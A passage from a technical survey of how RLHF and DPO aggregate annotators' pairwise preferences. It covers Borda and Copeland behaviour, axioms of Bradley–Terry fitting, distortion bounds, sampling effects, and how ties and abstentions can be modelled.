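These frequencies usually depend on a language model, because developers sample both responses from it and the kinds of response it gives most often also appear most often in the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) adapts the Borda result to this case. The fitted order ranks each response by the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly sampled alternative, and DPO gives the same order. For the 60/35/5 electorate, response a comes out ahead if the sampled model refuses (response c) less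 than two ninths of the time (about 22%). Two developers could therefore hire the same annotators, start from models that refuse 10% and 30% of the time, and end up favoring different responses.

Choosing uniformly from a list of responses isn't neutral either, because someone has to decide which responses to include. Suppose the list has two direct answers, two answers with warnings and one refusal, and annotators split evenly between near-copies. Each direct answer has a Borda total of 2.30 and each answer with warnings has 2.25, so the direct answers win, whereas the answer with warnings won when there was one response of each kind. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that near-copies can shift the standard fit in this way, and proposes giving less weight to responses that resemble others in the data. In an experiment with language models as annotators, adding near-copies changed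 the standard reward model much more than the reweighted one. Reweighting requires a measure of similarity, and whether two differently worded refusals count as one response or two is partly a matter of judgment.

The choice of pairs affects the ranking most when majority preferences form a cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a cycle to show that the fitted reward depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. In Condorcet's example, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x by the same majority, so all three get the same score if each pair appears equally often. If x–y appears more often than the other pairs, x comes first. A developer could also put y first by showing y–z more often, or z first by showing z–x more often.

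### When a best fit exists

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied Bradley–Terry training and similar methods as voting rules whose input is a set of comparisons. They first worked out when the method gives an answer. In a graph of the comparisons, each response is a point, and an arrow runs from one response to another if the first has beaten the second at least once. If we ignore the direction of the arrows, the responses form one or more connected groups. A finite best fit exists if and only if, within each group, every response can be reached from every other by following the arrows. The fit is unique, apart from adding a constant to every score, if and only if there is just one group.

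A response that has won but never lost breaks the first condition, because raising its score always makes the data more probable. Ordinary RLHF data break both conditions. When a prompt has two responses and one comparison, the winner has never lost. Responses to different prompts belong to separate groups, so the data don't determine their relative scores.

Real reward models still produce finite scores, because one network scores the responses to every prompt and can't fit each pair separately without limit. It learns about each pair largely from similar pairs in other prompts. So a, b and c are best read as kinds of response that recur across many prompts, such as direct answers and refusals. The theorems describe a reward model more closely the more it treats those prompts alike.

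### Which axioms the fit satisfies

#### Pareto efficiency

Noothigattu and colleagues state Pareto efficiency in terms of counts. If a beats b more often than it loses to b, and a has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other response, then a's score must be at least as high as b's. To prove this, they suppose that the best fit scores b higher, then swap the two scores. The swap makes the comparisons between a and b more probable overall, because most favor a. It also makes the comparisons with other responses more probable, because the response with more wins and fewer losses now has the higher score. The original scores were therefore not the best fit.

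The swap changes two scores and leaves the rest unchanged. A reward that is linear in features doesn't allow this, because changing a weight changes the score of every response with that feature. Linear models can therefore violate the axiom.

The condition on counts is also easy to miss. If all pairs appear equally often and every voter prefers a to b, a wins at least as often as b against each other response, and the Borda result puts it higher. With uneven counts, unanimity isn't enough, even when the model can give each response any score. Consider these voters:

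| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 60% | a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c |
| 35% | d ≻ c ≻ a ≻ b |
| 5% | c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b |

Suppose everyone prefers a to b, but annotators compare only a with c, b with d, and c with d. a beats c in 60% of their comparisons, b beats d in 60%, and d beats c in 95%. The model can match all three shares exactly by scoring a 0.41 points above c, b 0.41 above d, and d 2.94 above c. This puts b 2.94 points above a. Adding direct comparisons between a and b narrows the gap, but a doesn't overtake b until that pair appears about 31% as often as each of the others.

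#### Monotonicity

Monotonicity requires that an extra vote for a over b never lowers a's score relative to any other response and never raises b's. Noothigattu and colleagues call this their main result. It is difficult to prove because one new vote can move every score. They outline the proof for three responses, with a's score fixed at zero. When votes for a over b are added, the best score for b can't rise, because the new votes only make higher scores for b fit less well. For any given score for b, the best score for c doesn't depend on how many times a and b have been compared. It increases with b's score, because c's results against b fix its position relative to b. So when b's score falls, c's can't rise, and a gains on both.

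This gives annotators some assurance that an honest vote for a over b can't hurt a. But a can still fall when developers show a pair more often, because that adds votes on both sides, as happened with the additional a–c comparisons in the earlier example.

#### Pairwise majority consistency

Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to pooled comparisons fails pairwise majority consistency. In the counterexample from Noothigattu and colleagues, a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. Majorities rank the responses a ≻ b ≻ c, but the Bradley–Terry scores put b first at 0.316, followed by a at 0 and c at −1.256. Putting b far above c fits the eleven comparisons between them well, but slightly worsens the fit on the five between a and b.

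The counterexample has uneven counts, but the 60/35/5 electorate shows the same failure with equal counts. Noothigattu and colleagues also sampled datasets at random from all those with three responses and a clear majority ranking, and Bradley–Terry violated the axiom in 16.6% of them. That is very close to the one in six that the Borda result implies for equal counts. Real voters don't produce all combinations of shares equally often, so the figure is weak evidence of how often RLHF overrules a majority.

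#### Separability

The method also fails separability, because merging two datasets can reverse an order that holds in both. Suppose that in the first dataset a beats c by 6 to 4 and c beats b by 100 to 1, while in the second a beats c by 6 to 4 and b beats a by 100 to 1. When the datasets are fitted separately, a scores 0.41 points higher than c in each. In the combined fit, c scores about 3.9 points higher than a, because the strong evidence that c is better than b and b is better than a outweighs a's 12-to-8 lead over c.

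Bradley–Terry has this failure only when some pairs are compared more often than others. If each dataset compares all pairs equally often, the model ranks alternatives by total wins, and merging the datasets adds those totals together. A developer who buys comparisons from two vendors can't rely on this if the vendors show annotators different kinds of pairs.

### How much average satisfaction is lost

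Borda count measures how many people prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention the grants less. This helps the majority a little and hurts low-income students a lot. No training method can fully avoid this problem, because comparisons alone don't determine which response has the higher average value to users.

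Distortion measures the loss. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. For each population, they divide the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve by the average utility of the model a method produces. The method's distortion is the worst-case ratio over all populations. A distortion of 2 means users might get only half the average utility possible.

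Gölz and colleagues assume that each person answers according to a Bradley–Terry model of their own, preferring x to y with probability $\sigma\big(k(u(x)-u(y))\big)$. The constant k, which is β in their notation, measures how closely choices follow utilities. If people choose the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, k is about 4.6. The bounds assume unlimited comparisons and depend on

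$$D(k)=\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

which is close to k/2 when k is large and about 2.34 when k = 4.6.

| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D(k) | At least D(k) |
| Nash learning | Exactly D(k) | Exactly D(k) |
| RLHF and DPO | More than D(k), approaching k or more for large k, and at most D(k)² | Can grow exponentially with k, or without bound for some ways of choosing pairs |

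Nash learning trains a model to win at least half of its comparisons against any other permitted model. It uses the share of wins in each pair, regardless of how often the pair appears.

The first row follows from an example in which the data contain no useful information. Let k = 4.6, and suppose that about 2.3% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. The small group chooses the special response almost every time, and the large group chooses it slightly less than half the time, so every pair splits evenly. The special response is worth about 2.34 times as much on average as any other, but no method that uses only one comparison per person can identify it.

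#### Sampling from a different model

RLHF's exponential bound comes from a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and the responses the model gives. Suppose k = 4.6 and there are three responses, a, b and c. For 96% of people, c is worth 1, a is worth 0.22 and b is worth 0. For the other 4%, b is worth 1 and a and c are worth 0. On average, a is worth about five times as much as b. But b beats c in 4.9% of comparisons, while a beats c in only 4.6%, because the small group prefers b so strongly. If c makes up 98.5% of the sampled responses, nearly all the evidence about a and b comes from their comparisons with c, so b gets the higher score.

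This would do no harm if the trained model could give c, which has the highest score. But if the original model almost never gives c, the KL limit keeps c rare, and training mainly shifts probability from a to b. In the general version of this example, the ratio between the average utilities of a and b grows exponentially with k.

Developers who reuse a public dataset of other models' responses could create this kind of mismatch, though it would rarely be this extreme. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the same model that training starts from.

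#### Sampling pairs that go together

The result is worse when developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently. Gölz and colleagues construct a chain of responses, each of which narrowly beats the one before but is worth less on average. The population has three equal groups that all value the first response at 1/3. With k = 4.6, the second response could be worth 0 to one group and 0.49 to each of the others. Its average is 0.327 instead of 0.333, yet it wins 50.7% of comparisons with the first. Repeating this step with a different group losing out each time can bring the average arbitrarily close to zero. If nearly all comparisons are between neighbors in the chain, later responses get higher scores even though their average utility is lower.

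The worst case does not show how large typical losses are, and no developer would build such a chain deliberately. But comparing neighbors is natural, because developers usually test an improved model against the previous version. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models with a Bradley–Terry fit and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

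### Labeling each pair by majority vote

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, recommend training on the majority's verdict for each pair, which replaces the Borda order with the Copeland order. A response's share of the votes against each opponent is then 0 or 1, so its total is the number of opponents it beats by majority. This holds only if every pair has a majority verdict.

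The change discards the size of each majority, which leaves no basis for the size of the scores. A response that beats every other by majority never loses in the new dataset, so by Noothigattu and colleagues' condition, no finite best fit exists. Keeping the scores finite requires a penalty on large scores, and the gaps between scores then depend on that penalty instead of the votes.

When only one person judges each pair, as is usual, ordinary RLHF already follows Copeland on the recorded verdicts. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) had similarly likened reward-model training to computing Copeland winners. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement "largely incidental", a product of developers' limited budgets. The table shows how far the recorded verdicts can differ from the population's preferences. It gives the chance that each response wins both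 of its comparisons in the 60/35/5 electorate if a different person, chosen at random, judges each pair.

| Annotators per pair | Majority prefers a to b | a wins both comparisons | b wins both comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 36% | 38% |
| 3 | 65% | 42% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 47% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 57% | 25% |
| 25 | 85% | 72% | 15% |
| 95 | 98% | 95% | 2% |

With one annotator per pair, b wins both of its comparisons slightly more often than a, the true Condorcet winner, wins both of its own. With three annotators per pair, the number of answers HelpSteer3 keeps, a wins both less than half the time. For a to win both 95% of the time, each pair needs about 95 annotators. If the same people judge all three pairs, about 67 are enough, because everyone in this electorate ranks a either first or last, so a always wins both comparisons or loses both.

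A reward model doesn't need to get every prompt right, however, because it pools what it learns from many similar prompts. With one annotator per pair, pooling the single verdicts recovers the original shares of 60% for a over b, 60% for a over c and 95% for b over c, so the fit follows Borda again and b leads. With three annotators, the majority labels favor a over b and a over c 65% of the time each, and b over c 99% of the time. The shares for b then add up to 1.34 and those for a to 1.30, so b still leads. With five annotators, a leads by 1.37 to 1.32.

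Five annotators per pair is affordable for some datasets, but the number needed rises quickly as the vote gets closer. If a's majorities were 55% instead of 60%, it would take about 19 annotators per pair, and at 51% about 460. A fixed budget would then cover far fewer prompts. Developers who want the majority's choice could instead estimate the shares for each kind of pair from many prompts and apply the Copeland rule to the estimates, if they can decide which prompts and responses to group together.

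### Pairs that are missing for a reason

If developers know how often each pair appears, they can correct for uneven counts by weighting each comparison by the inverse of its pair's frequency, which recovers the fit for equal counts. This doesn't work for pairs that never appear, and it is unreliable for pairs that appear only a few times. The reason a pair is missing also matters, because its absence may depend on the model being trained or on the answers annotators would have given.

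#### Pairs from the current model

Many developers alternate between training a model and collecting comparisons of its latest responses. This concentrates effort on responses that users will see, but each round of training changes how often each response is compared, and so changes the voting rule for the next round. Suppose the original model gives a, b and c equally often in the 60/35/5 electorate. A reward model fitted to the first round of comparisons scores b highest. With β = 1, the trained model gives a 39% of the time, b 49% and c 13%. Refusals (c) are now below the 22% threshold, so a reward model fitted to comparisons of the new model's responses scores a highest.

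Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study such loops for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. IPO raises or lowers each response's probability directly according to its Borda score against the sampled responses. They construct majority preferences that form a clear ranking, but IPO can place the best response anywhere except last, depending on the sampling. When the preferences contain a Condorcet winner, there is always a sampling distribution that puts it first. Suitable distributions favor responses that people already prefer, as a well-trained model tends to do, but choosing one deliberately requires some knowledge of the preferences that the data are collected to measure.

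Sampling can't change IPO's order if, whenever a ranks above b and b above c, a's majority over c is at least as large as a's over b and b's over c. Preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model always meet this condition. The 60/35/5 electorate does not, because a beats c with 60% while b beats c with 95%. Even when the order can't change, sampling the preferred responses more often can widen the gaps between them and make the model's output less varied. Over many rounds, the model can collapse onto a few responses, or keep oscillating if the preferences are cyclic. Chen and colleagues show that using less aggressive updates and limiting the share of responses drawn from the current model can prevent this.

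*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) considers a compromise in which the first response comes from the current model and the second is drawn uniformly from the rest of a fixed list, which keeps rare responses in the data. If the current model gives a and b equally often, a wins in the 60/35/5 electorate only when refusals fall below about 7%, compared with 22% when both responses come from the model.

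Developers also build pairs by sampling N responses, choosing the best and pairing it with a rejected one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that this changes the scores but preserves the ranking if the rejected response is drawn independently of the best one. They recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller N when generating responses is the main constraint. Their result assumes a single underlying scale of quality, so the ranking may not be preserved when the choice of best response depends on who is choosing.

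#### Pairs that annotators skip

Annotators may skip a comparison because it is hard, and people are often divided on hard comparisons. Suppose annotators skip half of the a–b and a–c pairs but none of the b–c pairs, and whether they skip a pair doesn't depend on which option they prefer. The recorded share of annotators who prefer each option in a pair stays correct, but a–b and a–c make up a smaller part of the pooled data. Developers who log the skipped pairs can restore the original weights.

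Skipping does more damage when it depends on which response the annotator prefers. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators prefer a to b but find the choice close, and half of them skip it, while the 40 who prefer b feel strongly and all answer. The recorded votes are 30 for a and 40 for b, so a's share falls from 60% to 43%. Reweighting the pair, using majority labels or adding more annotators can't correct this, because all of them start from the wrong share.

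## What ties, abstentions and forced choices conceal

Many annotation tools don't let annotators skip a comparison. The annotator has to pick one response, and the dataset stores that pick the same way as a strong preference. A developer reading the dataset later can't tell how many annotators favored neither response, or why.

### Four reasons to favor neither response

Suppose a tenant writes, "My landlord is keeping my $900 deposit because of a stain on the carpet. Write him a letter." The first response is a stern letter that quotes a housing law and threatens to sue. The second is a friendly letter that offers to split the cost of cleaning. Four annotators read both letters, and none prefers either.

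| Reason | What the annotator thinks | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Both letters would work equally well. | Use either one |
| Incomparability | One letter is better for recovering the money and the other for staying on good terms, and neither advantage outweighs the other. | Ask the tenant which matters more |
| Not knowing | The stern letter is better if the law it quotes exists, but the annotator has no idea whether it does. | Find an annotator who can check |
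| Refusing both | Both letters are bad, because the model should first have asked where the tenant lives and who made the stain. | Collect a better response |

Under forced choice, all four annotators produce the same kind of record, with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. If each of them picks at random, the votes split 2–2 only 37.5% of the time. The rest of the time, the data contain a majority for a letter that nobody preferred. A 3–1 vote on its own would put the two scores 1.10 points apart.

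When annotators can declare a tie, they often do. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) counted ties in 29.4% of the comparisons in a public dataset from Chatbot Arena, where users ask two models a question and vote on the answers. But a single tie button doesn't show which of the four reasons an annotator had. Rating systems usually count a draw as evidence that the two models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) finds that the difficulty and subjectivity of the question predict draws better than the closeness of the models' ratings does. For example, if a question is easy enough, a strong model and a weak one will both get it right.

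### Three quantities behind one percentage

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much forced choices can reveal about a single question, meaning one prompt with two responses. Each time a person considers the question, they may prefer the first response (+1), prefer the second (−1) or have no strict preference (0), for any of the four reasons. Let m be a person's average value over many occasions, and let a be the share of occasions on which that person has no strict preference. Three quantities then describe the population:

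- The average direction, $\mu=\mathbb{E}[m]$, runs from −1, if everyone always prefers the second response, to 1, if everyone always prefers the first.
- Persistent disagreement, $\tau=\mathrm{Var}(m)$, measures how much people's own averages differ. It is 0 if they are all the same and 1 if half the people always prefer one response and half always prefer the other.
- The share with no strict preference is $\alpha=\mathbb{E}[a]$.

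Saravanan and colleagues assume that a person with no strict preference who has to choose flips a fair coin. The expected share of forced choices for the first response is then $(1+\mu)/2$. This formula doesn't contain τ or α, so if each answer comes from a different person, no number of forced choices is enough to estimate them.

A 50–50 split shows that μ is 0, but at least three very different populations would produce it.

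| Population | τ | α | Forced choices | Same person answers differently the second time | Answers with a "no preference" option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the two responses | 0 | 0 | 50–50 | 50% | 50% first, 50% second |
| Two firm camps of equal size | 1 | 0 | 50–50 | 0% | 50% first, 50% second |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50–50 | 50% | 100% no preference |

These populations call for different decisions. A developer might average out the wavering, but should consider giving the two camps different responses. If nobody has a preference, it may be useful to ask people why. Any test that tries to tell two of these populations apart using only forced choices will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of them.

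Uneven splits have the same problem. The possible values satisfy $\alpha\le 1-|\mu|$ and $\tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$. If 70% of forced choices favor the first response, μ is 0.4, and α can be anything from 0 to 0.6. At one extreme, 70% of people firmly prefer the first response and 30% firmly prefer the second. At the other, 40% prefer the first and 60% have no preference, but half of that 60% pick the first when forced to choose, so it still gets 70% of the choices. The best-fitting gap between the scores is 0.85 points in both cases, even though favoring the first response goes against the preferences of 30% of people in one population and nobody in the other.

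### Asking the same person twice

Developers can measure persistent disagreement by repeating questions and recording each forced choice as +1 or −1. The product of two answers is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so the chance that they differ is (1 − average product)/2.

Two people chosen at random answer independently, and each answer averages μ. Their average product is therefore μ², and they disagree with probability

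$$D_{\text{between}}=\frac{1-\mu^2}{2}.$$

Now take one person who answers twice. If the second answer doesn't depend on the first, the average product for that person is m². Across the population it is $\mathbb{E}[m^2]$, which equals μ² + τ, because a variance is the average square minus the square of the average. The two answers differ with probability

$$D_{\text{within}}=\frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}.$$

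Subtracting gives

$$D_{\text{between}}-D_{\text{within}}=\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Coin flips and momentary wavering raise both rates equally, so they cancel. What remains is the disagreement that comes from people having different averages.

Suppose annotators disagree with one another on 27% of questions, about the rate among InstructGPT's annotators. If they never contradicted themselves, τ would average 0.54. If they contradicted themselves on 20% of questions, it would average 0.14, and at 27% it would be zero. So the same rate of disagreement could come from people who have stable but different preferences, or from people who are all equally inconsistent on the same questions.

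The formula also holds for averages over many questions, so a developer needs to repeat only some of them. In this example, repeating 1,000 questions spread across the dataset would give the average τ to within about 0.05, if the rate of disagreement between people is already known accurately.

### Offering a "no preference" option

Repeated forced choices don't reveal α, the share of people with no preference, because these people contradict themselves half the time, and so do people who waver. If the comparison includes a "no preference" option, α is the share of people who use it, and μ is the share who choose the first response minus the share who choose the second. But the option doesn't distinguish people who waver from people with firm, opposing preferences, so a developer who wants all three quantities needs to both repeat the comparisons and offer the option.

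The simplest design is to ask the same people twice and let them abstain both times. Saravanan and colleagues show that this also reveals whether the same people keep abstaining, and whether those who often abstain tend to favor one response when they do choose.

A single "no preference" option measures only the total share of comparisons in which annotators have no strict preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that distinguishing ties from incomparability requires a separate button for each. The same reasoning applies to annotators who don't know which response is better and those who reject both.

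### Simulations and assumptions

Saravanan and colleagues tested these results on three groups of 120 simulated questions. In the first group, nearly all the disagreement was noise (τ and α were both 0.02). The second had substantial persistent disagreement (τ = 0.35), and in the third many people had no preference (α = 0.35). The average directions were the same in all three, so forced choices couldn't distinguish the groups.

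A simple rule classified each question by checking whether its estimates of τ and α exceeded 0.15. With 512 forced choices per question and no other data, the best strategy was to guess the same kind every time, which is right a third of the time. When repeated answers were added, the rule identified the questions with persistent disagreement but could not tell missing preferences from noise. When the "no preference" option was added instead, it identified the missing preferences but could not tell persistent disagreement from noise. It identified all three kinds only when both were added.

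Even then, classifying individual questions takes a lot of data. The simulations used at most 64 repeated pairs per question, which leaves a standard error of about 0.12 in the estimate of τ. With 64 pairs, about 15% of the noisy questions would still look persistently divided. The published formula requires about 20,000 repeated pairs per question to guarantee with 95% confidence that all 360 questions are classified correctly. That bound is very conservative, but it suggests estimating τ for groups of similar questions rather than for each question separately.

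The study used only simulated annotators that followed the model exactly, so its tests confirm the algebra but don't show how people behave. Real annotators could depart from the model in several ways.

People without a preference may not pick each response equally often when forced to choose. Suppose 30% of people prefer the longer response, 30% prefer the shorter one, and 40% have no preference but pick the longer one three quarters of the time. The longer response then gets 60% of the forced choices, although equal numbers prefer each. Saravanan and colleagues show that if the size of this bias is unknown, forced choices don't even determine μ. Developers can shuffle the order of responses to cancel a habit of picking whichever comes first, but not a habit of picking the longer one.

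Repeated answers may not be independent either. If everyone is wavering but half of them remember their first answer and repeat it, people contradict themselves only 25% of the time. The formula then gives τ = 0.5, although the true value is 0. Waiting longer before repeating the question reduces this problem but also gives people time to change their minds.

Even an accurate τ doesn't explain why people differ. Two annotators may disagree because they have different values or because they read the instructions differently, and the disagreement persists in both cases.

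### Why annotators disagree in real datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair and could declare a tie or say whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. The paper counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless everyone's preferences were slight or absent. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

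The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. The table shows six of them. A pair can have more than one cause, so the percentages overlap.

| Apparent cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Gold or silver necklace as a gift, answered in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot, compared in a list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
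| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server," answered with a self-description or a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | Two different algorithms offered for the same mathematical problem | 14% | 24% |
| Style of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |

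More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters of taste or unclear requests. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotation errors. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators, and when three of the researchers labeled the same pairs independently, they agreed only moderately. No one answered the same question twice for the study, so it can't show how many annotators would still have preferred a short answer the next day.

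The results on reward models don't depend on those interpretations. A Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its favored response an average 79% chance of winning when annotators agreed and 80% when they diverged. Training on every individual label lowered both figures to about 67%. Small gaps between scores identified the divided pairs no better than chance. The standard models the researchers trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is chance.

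A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, instead of a single number, was better at identifying pairs that divide annotators. It treats a difference of less than half a point as a tie, and larger differences as slight or significant preferences. On MultiPref, it picked the preferred response about as accurately as the standard model and scored 0.615 at identifying divided pairs. A version trained to predict how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2, which means that, given one divided and one undivided pair, it would pick out the divided one about 65% of the time. This is an improvement, but still far from good enough to replace asking several people.

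AI judges also tend to pick a winner. The judge that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested on MultiPref picked one for 74% of the pairs on which annotators diverged and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions, even though ties included cases where both responses were poor. An AI judge can therefore in effect make forced choices even when the instructions allow ties.

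This matters for how developers evaluate cautious models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts that their reward model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. In 21, people could reasonably disagree about whether the model should answer or refuse, and the judge preferred the answer every time. In six others, one model asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and the judge preferred the other model's response in five of those cases.

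### Models that accept ties

The Bradley–Terry model gives all the probability to wins and losses, so a developer who has recorded ties needs a model that can use them. Two extensions, from 1967 and 1970, add a probability for ties. In both, let d be the first response's score minus the second's.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper assumed that judges can't perceive small differences. A judge reports a preference only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold h, which gives

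$$P(1\succ 2)=\sigma(d-h),\qquad P(2\succ 1)=\sigma(-d-h),$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Roger Davidson wanted ties to leave the odds between the two responses unchanged. In that model,

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu},$$

where ν controls how common ties are. With h = 0 or ν = 0, both models reduce to Bradley–Terry.

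*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses h = log 3 (about 1.10) and ν = 1, the values needed for equally good responses to tie half the time. The table shows the results with these settings when the first response scores two points higher than the second.

| Model | First response wins | Tie | Second response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
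| Bradley–Terry | 88.1% | – | 11.9% |
| Rao–Kupper | 71.1% | 24.6% | 4.3% |
| Davidson | 53.4% | 39.3% | 7.2% |

Discarding ties is harmless under the Davidson model but exaggerates differences under Rao–Kupper. Under Davidson, the first response still wins 7.4 times as often as the second, as in Bradley–Terry, so fitting Bradley–Terry to the remaining answers recovers the two-point gap. Under Rao–Kupper, the first response wins 16.5 times as often, and the same procedure gives a gap of 2.8 points.

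In both models, a tie is evidence that the two scores are close. This is appropriate when the annotator is indifferent. But if annotators tie the two letters to the landlord because both are bad, fitting either model moves the letters' scores closer together without lowering them. If they tie the letters because none of them knows whether the quoted law exists, the scores also move closer together, even though one letter may be much better.

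### Training language models on ties

The tie-aware method from Guo and colleagues, called Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization (TODO), puts a Rao–Kupper model into DPO. The gap d now comes from the language model's own probabilities, as in ordinary DPO. The loss for a pair with a clear preference is

$$-\log\sigma(d-h),$$

and the loss for a tied pair is

$$-\log\big[(e^{2h}-1)\,\sigma(d-h)\,\sigma(-d-h)\big].$$

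The first loss pushes the preferred response to lead by a margin. The second is smallest when d = 0, so training on a tie narrows the gap whichever response is ahead. Ordinary DPO needs one of the tied responses to be labeled as preferred, and always pushes that one up and the other down.

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, two small open models, on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They counted a pair as tied if GPT-4 had given both responses the same score, and varied the share of ties from 0 to 30%. The table shows the results on MT Bench, a test of conversation that GPT-4 Turbo scored out of 10.

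| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. But it did better even when the data had no ties, so some of its advantage comes from the margin. For Mistral, replacing clear preferences with ties made both methods worse. TODO also averaged higher on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, for both models and at every share of ties, but those tests don't measure how well a model follows people's preferences.

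Guo and colleagues trained Mistral on human votes from Chatbot Arena, which are more relevant here, and tested how often it predicted the preferred response. Including ties as 17% of the data raised TODO's accuracy from 76.8% to 78.5% and lowered DPO's from 77.5% to 76.3%. On UltraFeedback, though, including ties slightly lowered TODO's accuracy. The evidence that ties improve the trained model is therefore modest and mixed.

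Chen, Yang and colleagues found a different benefit in translation and summarization. Adding nearly tied pairs to the training data made ordinary DPO worse, but versions built on Rao–Kupper or Davidson performed about as well with ties as ordinary DPO did without them, and they stayed closer to the original model. These versions also recognized ties better. On new translation pairs, a DPO model trained only on clear preferences correctly classified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the ties, using the Rao–Kupper formula and the best of three settings. The Rao–Kupper version, trained with ties, classified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties correctly.

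### The case for forced choice

A "no preference" button also gives annotators an easy way to avoid a hard decision. An annotator paid per judgment may press it without reading carefully, in which case α measures effort as well as preference. Abstentions, like skipped comparisons, distort the vote when annotators who favor one response abstain more often than those who favor the other. Requiring everyone to answer would correct this distortion, provided that annotators with weak preferences answer according to them.

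Weak preferences can be informative when there are many of them. Suppose half of annotators would press a "no preference" button if they had one, and the other half favor the first response by 55 to 45. With the button, a developer needs about 540 annotators to identify the majority preference correctly 95% of the time. Without it, about 270 are enough if the undecided half also favor the first response by 55 to 45, but about 1,080 are needed if they choose at random. Whether forcing a choice helps therefore depends on whether people who say they have no preference actually have a weak one.

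There is little direct evidence on how stable weak preferences are. In a small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their slight preferences only a little more often than chance. Weak preferences may be less useful for training than for measuring what a majority prefers. Llama 3's developers discarded pairs with similar responses before DPO, and the translation and summarization experiments support that choice.

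Forced choice doesn't make careless annotators careful. Someone who would have pressed "no preference" without reading can pick a response without reading instead, which is harder to detect than declaring a tie on nearly every question.

Developers can combine the two designs by first asking which response the annotator leans toward, then asking whether that is a real preference and, if not, which of the four reasons applies. The second question should add little time, since the annotator has already read both responses. HelpSteer3 does part of this by letting annotators mark both responses as invalid.

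## Statistical models of noisy partial rankings

The Bradley–Terry model gives a probability to a single comparison. Annotators also name favorites, rank short lists and judge several pairs that overlap. To learn from such ballots, statisticians usually suppose that each annotator has a complete ranking in mind, drawn at random from some distribution, and reports part of it. The probability of the ballot is then a sum over all the complete rankings that fit it:

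$$P(\text{ballot})=\sum_{\sigma\ \text{fits the ballot}}P(\sigma).$$

If an annotator names a as the favorite of three responses, their complete ranking could be a ≻ b ≻ c or a ≻ c ≻ b, so the probability of that answer is the sum of the probabilities of these two rankings. These models don't need complete rankings as data, but they assume that annotators have them. The models differ in the probabilities they assign to the rankings.

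### Random utility models

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a person's impression of an item varies around a fixed value. In a random utility model, each response has a true score, the annotator perceives that score plus some random noise, and the ballot lists the responses in the order of their perceived scores. Thurstone used normally distributed noise. The Plackett–Luce model uses a slightly skewed distribution, the Gumbel, because it leads to a simple formula. If each response has a weight $w=e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, then

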